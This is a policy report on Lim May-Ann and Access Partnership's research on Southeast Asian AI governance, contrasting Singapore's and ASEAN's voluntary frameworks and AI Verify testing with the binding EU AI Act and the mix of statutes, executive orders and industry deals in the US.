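# Lim May-Ann on how Asian AI regulation differs from the EU and US models

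## Lim May-Ann and what she has said about AI regulation

Lim May-Ann (林美安), also written May-Ann Lim, is a technology-policy specialist in Singapore. She works for Access Partnership, a consultancy that advises technology companies and governments, and directs its think tank, the Access Partnership Institute. She is associated with the claim that Asian governments prefer voluntary guidance on artificial intelligence and leave room for innovation, while the European Union has passed a binding law and the United States has taken its own approach.

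Soft law means guidelines, frameworks and standards for conduct that carry no legal penalty if ignored. Binding law means statutes and regulations that authorities can enforce, usually with fines. A horizontal AI law, such as the EU AI Act, covers AI across all sectors. The law scholar Lim How Khang explains in *Assurance as Infrastructure* that Singapore has no such law and relies on existing ones. Light-touch governance means working mainly through soft law and existing statutes, and writing new binding rules only for specific harms.

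Much of the argument concerns the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), whose AI documents are not binding. Southeast Asian countries "largely favour a soft law approach", according to the Tech for Good Institute's *The Balancing Act*, which cites voluntary guidelines in Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand.

### Career

According to her curriculum vitae, Lim joined TRPC, a technology research firm in Singapore, in November 2011 and left as its managing director in May 2021. She was also executive director of the Asia Cloud Computing Association, an industry body, from December 2013 to November 2021, and has been its emeritus director since.

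She moved to Access Partnership in June 2021. She ran the firm's Fair Tech Institute until the end of 2023 and its data governance work in 2024. In December 2024 she became Director of Multilateral Relations, Data Policy, and Partnerships. That same month she also became executive director of the Coalition for Cybersecurity in Asia-Pacific, another industry association. Since 2019 she has also sat on Singapore's Data Protection Appeal Panel, which hears appeals against the national privacy regulator's decisions. Her third term runs to 2026.

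AI is one of many subjects Lim has worked on. Her MWC Shanghai speaker biography, *May-Ann Lim*, also lists cybercrime, digital identity and payment infrastructure, submarine cables and satellite connectivity, and credits her as an author of INTERPOL's guidebook on national cybercrime strategies.

### Her own words on the comparison

No English-language interview, talk, article or post has turned up in which Lim herself compares the Asian, European and American approaches, though there may be one in Chinese. The work under her name alone covers related subjects. On Access Partnership's podcast, she talked with Chris Locke of the Internet Society Foundation about securing the internet, while two colleagues, Meghan Chilappa and Matthew Sharp, did the episode on AI governance. Singapore Technology Week's page *May-Ann Lim* lists two sessions for her in October 2025, one on secure software development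 with AI and the other on hunting for cyber threats. The Asian Development Bank's profile of her, *Lim May-Ann*, carries an article on how policymakers can help start-ups use cloud computing.

The nearest thing to a public appearance on the comparison is a panel. On 27 May 2025, at the conference Asia Tech x Singapore, Lim moderated a 40-minute session whose agenda survives as Informa Connect's *East Meets West on AI Regulation, Ethics and Safety* (2025). Her panellists were:

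- Andrew Staples of the consultancy GeoPol Asia
- Josh Lee Kok Thong of the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank
- John Hearty, who heads AI governance at Mastercard
- Anna Aden of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change
- Nick Catino of the payroll company Deel

The agenda listed the EU AI Act and the GDPR, Europe's data protection law, alongside "Asia's evolving regulatory landscape". It also covered AI safety (bias, transparency, robustness and security) and how businesses can comply with the various standards. It did not mention American regulation by name. The session is evidence that Lim works on the comparison, but not of which model she prefers, because the organisers chose the topics and a moderator mostly asks questions.

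Her employer, Access Partnership, has said more on the subject. *What's next for AI global governance?* (2024) summarises a webinar that contrasted the EU's safety-focused Act with China's swift, centralised oversight. Ali Azeem of the firm hosted the webinar, and both panellists came from outside the firm. An essay on the firm's website, *The Flavours of Ethical AI in Asia*, describes differences within the region. For instance, Japan wrote its AI principles around an ageing population and labour shortages, while China drew up its own from the top down. According to the essay, such differences are likely to carry over into regulation, which would count against the idea of a single Asian model.

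No known statement comparing Asian AI regulation with the EU and US models is Lim's alone. She wrote the research brief described below with five colleagues, and no passage in it is credited to her individually. The webinar summary and the essay can be attributed only to her employer.

### The research brief *Responsible AI in Southeast Asia*

*Responsible AI in Southeast Asia* (2024) is the most substantial text on AI governance that carries Lim's name. She and five others at Access Partnership (Jonathan Gonzalez, Abhineet Kaul, Sarah Lee, Peter Lovelock and Li Xing) completed it in February 2024. It came out of an 18-month project with the ASEAN Secretariat, the US Agency for International Development (USAID), then the main US aid agency, and DAI, a development contractor. USAID and DAI staff guided the authors.

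The study covered the ten countries that then made up ASEAN, plus Timor-Leste. It combined desk research with interviews, workshops and one-on-one discussions between March and November 2023, which reached more than 170 AI practitioners in industry, government, universities and non-profit groups. The footnotes cite these consultations collectively, dozens of times, so readers can't tell how many people held a given view or whether officials and companies disagreed.

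Six of the eleven economies had a national AI strategy: Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and Viet Nam. The brief assesses whether these strategies took ethics seriously by searching them for words such as "fair", "ethical", "trustworthy" and "responsible". Five of the six used most of these words. Viet Nam's was the exception, though the brief is inconsistent about it. The text reports none of the key concepts, while the accompanying table ticks the column for "responsible". The brief calls the method an approximation, which is fair, since a word count in a translated strategy document reveals little about what a ministry does.

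Their more useful finding is that governments in the region could write AI policies well enough but struggled to carry them out, because agencies lacked budgets or authority, or pursued conflicting goals. Other laws sometimes conflicted with the policies. Thailand was promoting an AI industry while tightly controlling online speech, and Indonesia was doing so while restricting where companies could store data and whether they could send it abroad. Officials and business leaders also tended to see AI as a way to cut costs and attract venture capital, and to give responsible use a lower priority.

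The brief also points out that the words "minority" and "indigenous" appeared in neither the national AI strategies nor the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics, the voluntary regional guidance of 2024. Developers train most AI systems on Western data in English, and the brief warns that this could deepen existing ethnic and religious divisions.

**The economic argument.** To persuade governments that care mostly about growth, the authors tried to put a price on responsible AI. They began with a 2020 projection by the consultancy Kearney that AI could add up to $950 billion to the region's economy by 2030. Responsible use, they estimated, would add at least another $230 billion, by limiting harms and so encouraging more people to adopt AI. The brief does not spell out the arithmetic, but its numbers fit if Kearney's figure is 80 percent of the full potential and harms suppress the remaining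 20 percent:

950 ÷ 0.8 − 950 ≈ 237

The same step raises Singapore's projected gain from 18 to 22.5 percent of GDP, which matches the 4.5 extra points the brief reports. The result depends entirely on the 20 percent figure, and the brief's only source for that figure is its own consultations. The brief presents the result as a first attempt, and it is better read as an informed guess about direction than as a forecast.

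The benchmarking framework centres on 40 questions that a government can use to assess its own progress. Six concern national AI laws, policies and agencies; ten, principles and standards for responsible AI; nine, skills and investment; and fifteen, the people and organisations that reduce harm. Some are factual, such as whether the country has a body to coordinate AI policy. Others call for judgement, such as whether that body has a clear mandate, a budget and enough standing to do its job.

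The first question is whether the country has a national AI "policy / strategy / law / regulation / framework", and any of these will do. Several later questions, such as those on privacy safeguards and bias checks, treat measures that companies adopt for themselves the same as measures that the government imposes. A country could therefore do well without any binding rules on AI. The framework's neutrality between soft and binding law is itself a position in the dispute over voluntary and binding rules, since a European regulator would hardly treat a company's own promise and a legal duty as interchangeable.

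The framework also presents privacy or data laws as a possible obstacle, with a question on whether they "directly contradict other AI-enabling efforts". But another question, based on an idea from workshop participants, is whether anyone checks that developers implement responsible AI measures.

The authors insist they do not mean to rank countries, but they sort AI ecosystems into three levels of maturity and give separate advice for each.

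| Level | Condition of the AI ecosystem | Advice to the government |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Basic building blocks are missing | Write a national strategy, centralise its coordination, fund it, teach AI skills, improve connectivity |
| Promising | Conditions are generally good, but institutions coordinate poorly | Put responsible AI at the centre of policy, coordinate across government, match training to the labour market |
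| Advanced | The ecosystem is mature and has governance frameworks | Make AI serve all social groups, share knowledge with less mature economies, update policies regularly |

None of the eleven pieces of advice in the table is for a government to pass an AI law. The ten general recommendations also lean away from legislation. Under them, governments would support the ASEAN Guide, help shape international standards, use risk and impact assessments, and continue with "guiding principles, voluntary frameworks, and standards and certifications". ASEAN would follow its own path while monitoring the effects of the EU AI Act.

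The landscape overview groups the EU, the United States and China as the places that make most decisions on global AI governance. The authors worry that Southeast Asia will have to follow rules that others wrote. Experts told them that multilateral texts such as UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which all eleven economies had accepted, might suit the region better than any of the three powers' approaches. The authors add that "top-down, normative approaches seldom deliver results" in a region whose countries differ so much in money, institutions and priorities.

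This passage comes closest to the view that people attribute to Lim, but it is a narrower argument about governments' capacity to enforce rules. Brunei, Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and Timor-Leste had no AI strategy in early 2024, and a detailed statute is of little use to a government without the staff to enforce it. The argument weakens as governments gain capacity, and is weakest for Singapore, which scored 84.1 out of 100 on the 2022 AI readiness index that the brief cites, compared with 30.9 for Timor-Leste. It also does not directly cover Japan, South Korea or India.

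The authors also see drawbacks in soft law. Complaints take up much of the brief, which would probably surprise a reader who knew only the slogan about light-touch Asia. The authors list the lack of clear AI regulation among the region's problems, because old laws may fit new risks badly and leave companies with an expensive legal problem. They warn that ASEAN's habit of non-binding rules could leave gaps and contradictions between countries that share only broad principles. But they also caution against a "rush to regulation" without regional cooperation.

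### From the brief to the ASEAN Roadmap

The brief was intended as a first step towards the ASEAN Responsible AI Roadmap. Its benchmarking would supply the evidence, which the Roadmap would turn into goals, milestones and measures of success that each country could adapt to its own level. The Roadmap would also add case studies from more mature AI markets. In February 2024 the plan was to publish it within weeks, but the Roadmap covers 2025 to 2030.

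The brief was fairly clearly meant to give the Roadmap a diagnosis of where countries stand, advice by level of maturity, and the principle that each should move "at their own pace and in their own manner". Because the brief came first, it cannot show how much of this ASEAN kept. The link between the two does show that Lim and her co-authors were writing for governments that would act on the advice, in a process where the ASEAN Secretariat was a partner. A proposal for binding regional rules would have been out of place in that process.

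### Industry ties and the Institute's independence

Lim has led two industry associations and still leads the cybersecurity one. *Lim May-Ann*, a profile published by her employer, Access Partnership, also lists work with the Asia Internet Coalition, a trade body for large internet companies. Access Partnership says it has helped technology companies with "complex regulatory challenges" since 1999, though it advises governments too. Companies that sell in a dozen Asian markets have an interest in voluntary rules, and in rules that are similar across countries. Someone who has spent years representing them may come to find light-touch governance sensible partly for that reason.

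It is hard to tell how far her industry ties have shaped her view, because she has said so little on her own. The brief accuses big technology companies of hoarding AI talent and investment, and it was a project with an aid agency, so it does not read like a lobbying document. She also sits on the Data Protection Appeal Panel, which puts her close to the enforcement of a binding statute. Her industry ties are a good reason to check the claim about Asia against the laws themselves, but they do not make it wrong.

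Access Partnership says its Institute "operates with editorial independence" and that its research is either self-funded or openly grant-supported. On the same page, the firm says the Institute draws on its consultants, and it invites enquiries about commissioned work, with Lim as the contact. The page describes no board or disclosure rule that would limit clients' influence.

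## The case for voluntary governance in Singapore and ASEAN

Singapore's reliance on soft law isn't due to weak institutions, and its ministers give other reasons for it. ASEAN has borrowed much of Singapore's guidance for the region.

### The Model AI Governance Framework

Singapore launched the framework at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2019 and issued a second edition a year later. The publisher was the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), the privacy regulator whose decisions Lim's appeal panel reviews. The guidance is for organisations of any size or sector that deploy AI at scale, but not for companies that only update off-the-shelf software with new AI features.

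The PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020) has two guiding principles. Decisions that involve AI should be explainable, transparent and fair, and AI should be human-centric, putting people's well-being and safety first. The PDPC concedes that perfect explainability, transparency and fairness are impossible, and wants organisations to get as close as they can.

The practical advice covers four areas:

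- internal governance, such as giving particular staff responsibility for AI and training them
- the level of human involvement in decisions
- operations, including checks on data for bias and regular review of models
- communication with the people affected, including channels for feedback

Mastercard, whose head of AI governance later sat on Lim's panel, appears as an example of the first area. It scores each proposed AI project for risk, sending high-risk ones to a council of executives and data scientists and low-risk ones straight to development.

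To decide how much human involvement a decision needs, an organisation first states its commercial aim and lists the harms a wrong decision could cause. It then places the decision on a grid of the probability and severity of harm, and chooses one of three levels of oversight.

| Level | What the person does | The PDPC's example |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | Makes every decision, with AI only advising | A doctor considers diagnoses that AI suggests |
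| Human-over-the-loop | Supervises and can take over | A driver changes the route on a GPS system |
| Human-out-of-the-loop | Nothing, and cannot override the AI | An online shop recommends products automatically |

In the PDPC's worked example, a shop wants AI to recommend food products. A bad recommendation does little harm, since the customer can ignore it, so the shop needs no human in the process even if bad recommendations are common. Harder cases, such as a rare but very serious harm, have no set answer. The PDPC suggests also considering whether the harm is reversible and whether human involvement is feasible, which it isn't in high-speed trading. For safety-critical systems, it recommends that a person be able to take control or that the system be able to shut down safely.

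The method is easy to follow and resembles risk-based regulation, except that the company measures the risk itself. A lender might rate a wrongly refused loan as a minor harm because the applicant can go elsewhere, but the applicant might well disagree. The PDPC wants companies to document their reasoning, but no outsider has to approve it.

Singapore has since extended the framework twice. It released a version for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, on 30 May 2024. This version has nine dimensions, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore launches Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024), and covers both model developers and the companies that use their models. The AI Verify Foundation's *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024) adds subjects such as incident reporting and content provenance, which means ways to show where content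 came from.

The version for AI agents dates from 22 January 2026. Agents can act for a user, such as by making a payment or changing a customer database. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a release from the digital ministry, summarises the advice, which is to limit what agents can do and which data they can reach, require human approval at important points, test agents throughout their use, and train the people who work with them. Humans remain accountable for what the agents do. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes a May 2026 update that added case studies and advice on systems with several agents and on agents from outside suppliers.

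### AI Verify

AI Verify lets companies show that they have followed principles like these. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates telecoms and media, launched it with the PDPC as a pilot in May 2022. IMDA's non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, now looks after it. The software has been open-source since June 2023, and a company can run it on its own premises without handing over its model or data.

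The process starts from the eleven principles in the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework*: transparency, explainability, reproducibility, safety, security, robustness, fairness, data governance, accountability, human oversight, and inclusive growth with social and environmental well-being. Each principle has desired outcomes, processes for achieving them, and evidence that the company has followed those processes. Under transparency, for example, one outcome is that users learn about the system's purpose, limits and risks. The process is to write a policy on communicating with consumers, and the evidence is the policy document.

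The company answers "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to each of these process checks. The AI Verify Foundation now lists 106 checks, up from 85 in 2023. The number of safety checks rose from 9 to 17, while the number of fairness checks fell from 10 to 6. A "yes" means that documents exist, which is weaker than evidence that customers understood what the company told them.

Technical tests cover only three of the principles, and the assessment of the other eight depends on documents alone. The tests are black-box tests, which examine the model's outputs for given inputs and ignore its inner workings. The explainability test estimates how much each input contributed to the predictions. The robustness test measures whether the model stays accurate after the software alters the data, and the fairness test compares results between groups, such as men and women.

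Finally, the software produces a report. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* (2023) covers an invented company whose model predicts whether loan applicants will default. The company answers "yes" to 32 checks, "no" to 29 and "not applicable" to 24. The model bases its predictions on eight inputs, including gender and race. It is 50 percent accurate on the original data and 26 percent accurate on the altered data. On two measures of accuracy, the gaps between genders reach about four percentage points.

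The sample report gives this model no overall score. It lists three out of three technical tests as successful, which only means that they ran. The report recommends no further action if the company finds the gap between genders acceptable. A lender that published such a report would be admitting a lot, including that its model was wrong half the time, but AI Verify doesn't require lenders to publish one.

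The Ministry of Communications and Information acknowledged these limits from the start, writing in *Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* (2022) that AI Verify does not define ethical standards or guarantee that a system is safe or free from bias. AI Verify is therefore a tool for disclosure, and customers would be wrong to treat it as a safety certificate.

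### Generative AI and the Global AI Assurance Pilot

The original toolkit worked for models that classify or predict, but could not test a chatbot. In May 2024 the Foundation released Project Moonshot, which tests applications built on large language models. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Moonshot tests an application with exam-style questions, such as whether nasi lemak is an Indian dish of coconut rice with braised chicken. It also does red teaming, which means deliberately attacking the application to find its weaknesses. The risks it covers are false statements, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leaks and malicious prompts. A year later the Foundation extended AI Verify's process checks to generative AI.

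In February 2025 IMDA and the Foundation began the Global AI Assurance Pilot to learn how to test generative AI in real use. They matched 17 organisations deploying generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms, from Singapore and eight other places. Each application had to be live or about to go live, and its tester could not be the organisation that had built or deployed it. Twelve applications were for internal users and five for outside users.

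The main lessons in the AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* are about testing methods. Ready-made benchmarks were rarely useful except for checking content safety in applications for outside users, so most testers wrote questions for the particular application. They usually had human reviewers or other language models judge the answers. The Foundation concluded that human review alone would be too slow at scale, and that models used as judges need careful design and calibration by people. The pilot is not evidence that AI in Singapore is safer than elsewhere, because the participants volunteered and the aim was to find out how to test.

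The pilot led to permanent arrangements. A Global AI Assurance Sandbox replaced it in July 2025 and matches companies with testers for up to three months at a time. The OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) notes that the sandbox does not give regulatory approval. Participants can keep regulators out of the exercise. The Foundation now accredits testing firms for 12 months at a time but does not monitor them continuously.

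### The ASEAN Guide and the EU's lobbying

While ASEAN officials were drafting regional guidance in 2023, the EU was trying to persuade Asian governments to adopt binding rules. European officials held talks with at least ten countries, including India, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the Philippines, according to a July 2023 Reuters story, published in BusinessWorld as *EU’s AI lobbying blitz gets lukewarm response in Asian countries*. They wanted to require technology companies to disclose copyrighted and AI-generated content. Alexandra van Huffelen, then the Dutch digital minister, hoped EU regulation would be "copied, applicable and mirrored", as the GDPR had been.

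The answers were polite and mostly negative. A Singaporean official said the government preferred to see how the technology developed before adapting its rules. Officials from Singapore and the Philippines worried that hasty regulation might stifle innovation, and a South Korean official was more interested in what the G7 was doing.

By October, ASEAN had a confidential draft of its Guide. Reuters' *Southeast Asia eyes hands-off AI rules, defying EU ambitions* reported that the draft, unlike the EU's AI Act, had no category of unacceptable risk. Senior officials in three ASEAN countries said the EU had pushed for regulation before anyone fully understood the harms and benefits. "We still want innovation," one official said. A European Commission spokesperson replied that the EU was "not seeking full harmonisation", only similar principles, a more modest aim than van Huffelen's. Almost all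 the Asian officials in both stories are anonymous, so their remarks are better evidence of the mood in a few ministries than of an agreed ASEAN position.

The final Guide, from ASEAN (2024), is voluntary and has no list of banned uses. Its seven principles include fairness, privacy and accountability. Its four areas of advice have almost the same titles as those in Singapore's framework, and companies choose among the same three levels of human oversight. The Guide does not replace any national law. Fong (2024), in *From Paper to Practice*, describes it as a practical guide for organisations rather than a policy playbook for governments, although the Guide also recommends that governments train workers, fund research and set up a regional working group, which Singapore now leads.

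ASEAN (2025) extended the Guide to generative AI, with case studies that include Project Moonshot and language models from Viet Nam and Thailand. ASEAN cannot make laws itself, so the effect of either document depends on the member states, as the US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN Releases Regional Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* points out.

### The arguments for voluntary rules

Lim's firm, Access Partnership, set out its own case in late 2023 in *AI Governance in Southeast Asia: Paving a Pragmatic Path*. The article's contacts are Jonathan Gonzalez and Li Xing, two of her co-authors on the research brief, so it can't be read as her personal view. The firm predicted that Southeast Asian governments would pick the parts of the EU, US and Chinese models that suited their economies rather than simply follow any of those powers, which they found "hegemonic". They would also combine voluntary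 risk assessments with trade agreements that help companies work across borders.

The most convincing argument for voluntary governance is its flexibility. Singapore published its framework for AI agents in January 2026 and revised it by May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, according to MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026). Few legislatures could amend a statute in four months. Guidance is easier to change partly because it isn't binding, but out-of-date rules are a real problem when the technology changes this fast.

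Technology executives told Reuters that ASEAN's approach limits the compliance burden in a region where local laws are already complex. That matters most to small firms, which can use AI Verify for free and adopt only the parts of the Model Framework they need. But much of the saving comes from being allowed to skip the work. A small firm that uses AI Verify still needs staff time for a hundred or so checks, and outside testers may charge fees, which IMDA plans to subsidise in part. The Model Framework also isn't meant for the many small firms that buy their AI off the shelf.

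Governments also hope to attract investment. The Future of Privacy Forum's *AI Verify* explains that Singapore avoids heavy regulation because it sees AI as central to its economy and doesn't want to drive innovation and investment away. Singapore is also too small to set the world's rules, so it tries to fit in with whatever larger powers decide. Access Partnership likewise expects governments to stay flexible to attract technology companies, but offers no figures showing that voluntary rules bring in investment.

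Singapore's ministers have put more weight on trust. S Iswaran, then the communications minister, described an approach that "facilitates innovation and safeguards public trust" in his foreword to the 2020 framework. At the launch of AI Verify in 2022, his successor, Josephine Teo, argued that more transparent companies would win greater public trust in AI. On this view, businesses have a reason to adopt good governance without compulsion because it helps them sell AI. That is plausible for a bank with a reputation to protect, but much less so for a company unknown to its customers.

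The research brief cites the region's diversity as a further reason for guidance, and lawyers at Squire Patton Boggs make the same argument in The National Law Review.

**Interoperability and the NIST crosswalk.** Companies that sell in many countries want to do their compliance work once. In October 2023 IMDA and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a crosswalk between AI Verify and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which is also voluntary. It sets the recommendations under NIST's four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) beside the matching parts of AI Verify (NIST, 2023). The first entry, on risk policies, matches items under nine AI Verify headings, from transparency to human oversight. A company that has used AI Verify in Singapore can show that work to an American customer who asks about NIST's framework.

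However, the match is loose. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore’s AI Verify Testing Framework* notes that one item in either framework can have several counterparts in the other, and that the crosswalk omits AI Verify's technical tests because NIST has no equivalent. In the second crosswalk, for generative AI, NIST (2025) matches one accountability check to nearly 20 actions, so completing the check can hardly amount to completing them all.

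The first crosswalk connects two voluntary frameworks. Access Partnership took it as proof that Singapore and the US were both "resolutely business-friendly" and similar enough to work together, but denied that Washington dictated Singapore's policy. The Foundation also lists mappings to an international management standard and the G7's code of conduct for advanced AI, but not to the EU AI Act. Interoperability has advanced most among frameworks that carry no penalties, although it would save companies the most money under rules that impose them.

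### Objections and replies

Technology companies have played a large part in writing the guidance. ASEAN officials sent the draft Guide to Meta, IBM and Google for comment, and Reuters mentioned no consumer group among the recipients. Ten companies, including Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft, tested AI Verify or commented on it before its launch. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM are now premier members of the Foundation. Supporters can fairly answer that testing is a young field and that companies have most of the expertise and all of the systems. IMDA has also published the software's code for anyone to inspect. These points justify company involvement in technical tests more than in deciding what to ban, because companies have an obvious interest in few bans or none.

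Companies may also be unsure what officials expect of them. The PDPC recommends "reasonable efforts" against bias, and AI Verify sets no thresholds, so a company can complete every check without knowing whether its system is good enough. IMDA says that standards are premature while testing methods are still developing, and that it will draw up benchmarks from experience. The assurance pilot was a step towards those benchmarks. But four years after AI Verify's launch, companies might reasonably want more definite answers. Lim and her co-authors raised a similar concern about unclear rules in their 2024 brief.

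The frameworks offer little to people harmed by AI. A rejected loan applicant may get an explanation and a channel for complaints if the lender chooses to provide them, but has no right to compensation under the frameworks. The PDPC deliberately left legal liability out of the Model Framework, which envisages algorithm audits only when a regulator requests them as part of an investigation. The government replies that existing laws still apply and that following the framework exempts nobody from them. That reply is sound where an existing law covers the harm, but otherwise the person has no remedy.

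The most basic objection to soft law is that companies can ignore it without penalty, and careless companies are the most likely to do so. Singapore's ministers seem to take this objection more seriously than they used to. In June 2026 the government was still planning a voluntary "nutrition label" for AI apps (Goh, 2026, *Singapore taking first steps on ‘nutrition label’ for AI apps*). By September Teo was saying that AI may eventually need a safety regime like civil aviation's (Lee, 2026, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*). In October she said Singapore was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses (CNA, 2026, *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses*).

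These remarks do not commit Singapore to an AI law. In November Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state, told Parliament that the government was developing safeguards and standards for AI agents with industry, regulators and international partners, according to AsiaOne's *'Who answers for AI agents?'* (2026). Still, aviation is an odd comparison for a government that wanted to keep its guidance voluntary, because airlines must follow safety rules.

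## The European and American models

The European Union regulates AI much as it regulates lifts, toys and medical devices. Developers must show that a risky system meets legal requirements before they can sell it, and authorities can fine them if it doesn't. The United States has no general AI law. It relies on older statutes, state laws and, increasingly, deals between the White House and a few large companies.

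### How the EU AI Act works

The EU AI Act has been in force since August 2024, but its duties take effect in stages. It also covers foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU, so a Singaporean developer with customers in Paris has to comply.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and has been in force since 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It also banned AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

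| Category | Examples | Main rule | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | Social scoring, harmful manipulation, most emotion recognition at work | Nobody may sell or use them | 2 February 2025 (new bans: 2 December 2026) |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | Hiring, credit scoring, marking exams | Developers and users have detailed safety duties | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | AI in medical devices | Similar duties, combined with product-safety checks | 2 August 2028 |
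| Systems with transparency duties | Chatbots, deepfakes | People must be able to tell that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 (marking the output of older generators: 2 December 2026) |
| Minimal-risk systems | Spam filters, video games | No special safety duties | None |
| General-purpose models | The models behind ChatGPT and Claude | Developers must document them and respect copyright | 2 August 2025 |

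High-risk systems are legal but must meet the most requirements. Luxembourg's business federation, FEDIL, lists these as risk and quality management, technical documentation, automatic logging, human oversight, accuracy and a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the requirements. For most stand-alone systems, including hiring tools, developers do this assessment themselves. Singapore also trusts companies to examine their own systems first, but the EU's requirements are law, and developers must keep the evidence for authorities to inspect.

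General-purpose models have separate rules because people can use them for almost anything. Their developers must give information to companies that build on the models and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of such models must also test for serious dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft.

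National authorities enforce most of the Act. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models, and the Commission has been able to fine their developers since August 2026. The Omnibus also put the Office in sole charge of many systems built on these models when the same corporate group develops the model and the system, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

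The maximum fines in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, are a fixed sum or a share of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher:

- €35 million or 7 percent for banned uses
- €15 million or 3 percent for breaches of most other duties, including those for general-purpose models
- €7.5 million or 1 percent for giving authorities false or misleading information

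Small firms generally face the lower of the two amounts.

### Arguments about the EU AI Act

Supporters of the Act point first to its enforceable rights. Unlike Singapore's framework, the Act lets a person harmed by AI complain to an authority and ask for an explanation of certain decisions involving high-risk systems. But a complaint does not bring compensation, and in 2025 the Commission dropped a separate proposal that would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI. The right to an explanation will also be of limited use until December 2027, when developers and users must start keeping the records needed for a good explanation.

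One law for 27 countries also suits companies, especially small ones, which would struggle most if they had to satisfy separate AI laws in, say, France and Germany. National authorities can still interpret the Act differently, and some countries were slow to name theirs. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a European Parliament briefing (Niestadt, 2026), lists these late appointments among the causes of delay, along with late technical standards.

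The Act was also supposed to give companies legal certainty, but the Omnibus has weakened that claim by showing that EU deadlines can move. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, and the postponement came into force six days before. Companies that had prepared on time had spent money early, and the law firm NetLaw expects some of them to have to adjust their compliance programmes again. Companies that had waited lost nothing. The delay was still defensible, since developers would otherwise have had to meet requirements without the standards that explain how.

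When it proposed the Act in 2021, the Commission estimated that complying would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, and that checking compliance would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. These sums are modest, but the estimates come from the institution that wanted the law. A company without a quality management system may also have to spend far more to set one up. The usual reply to concerns about cost is that most AI systems are not high-risk. The Omnibus also lets more mid-sized companies use the simplified documentation available to small firms.

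Critics also worry that the rules will become outdated. The Commission wrote its proposal before ChatGPT existed, and the EU then "scrambled" to cover generative models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The threshold of 10²⁵ operations may also become outdated, because developers keep finding ways to build better models with less computing. However, the Commission can update the threshold and the list of high-risk uses without a new law. Larger changes can also take less than a year. The European Commission proposed the amendments in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) on 19 November 2025, and the final text was in force about eight months later. Singapore was faster, revising its guidance on AI agents in four months.

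### How the United States regulates AI

Much of the regulation of AI in the US comes from older federal laws. Civil rights law applies to discrimination by software as well as by people, the Food and Drug Administration reviews AI in medical devices, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive customers about AI. Congress has also passed laws on narrower problems. The Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Tech Policy Press reported that the annual defence bill Congress passed that December covered how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI.

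Presidents set much of the remaining federal policy, which has changed direction more than once. In 2023 Joe Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Donald Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. In December 2025 he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The department later joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

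The White House became more worried about AI in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes as having "unprecedented cyber capabilities". In May, Trump cancelled a signing event for an executive order because he thought the text might threaten America's lead (Fortune, 2026). On 2 June he signed a version of it, Executive Order 14409. It asks developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). According to its text, the order does not create mandatory licensing.

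The arrangement may be less voluntary in practice. In October, Conner (2026) described it in *The Many Open Questions* as a de facto licensing system and noted that the administration had not published the framework behind it. Even which models it covered was unclear. Without published terms, companies outside the discussions can hardly plan for it.

The White House also has a public agreement with the industry, a one-page accord that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. It provides for four levels of checks on the companies, among them evaluation by outsiders and independent oversight at board level. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Trump called it "morally binding". This means that no court will enforce it. The companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to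 have minimum internal standards for safety controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

US states have written most of the country's binding AI-specific rules. California requires large developers of advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York has passed a similar law. CSIS sees an emerging consensus around such frameworks, despite federal opposition to state regulation.

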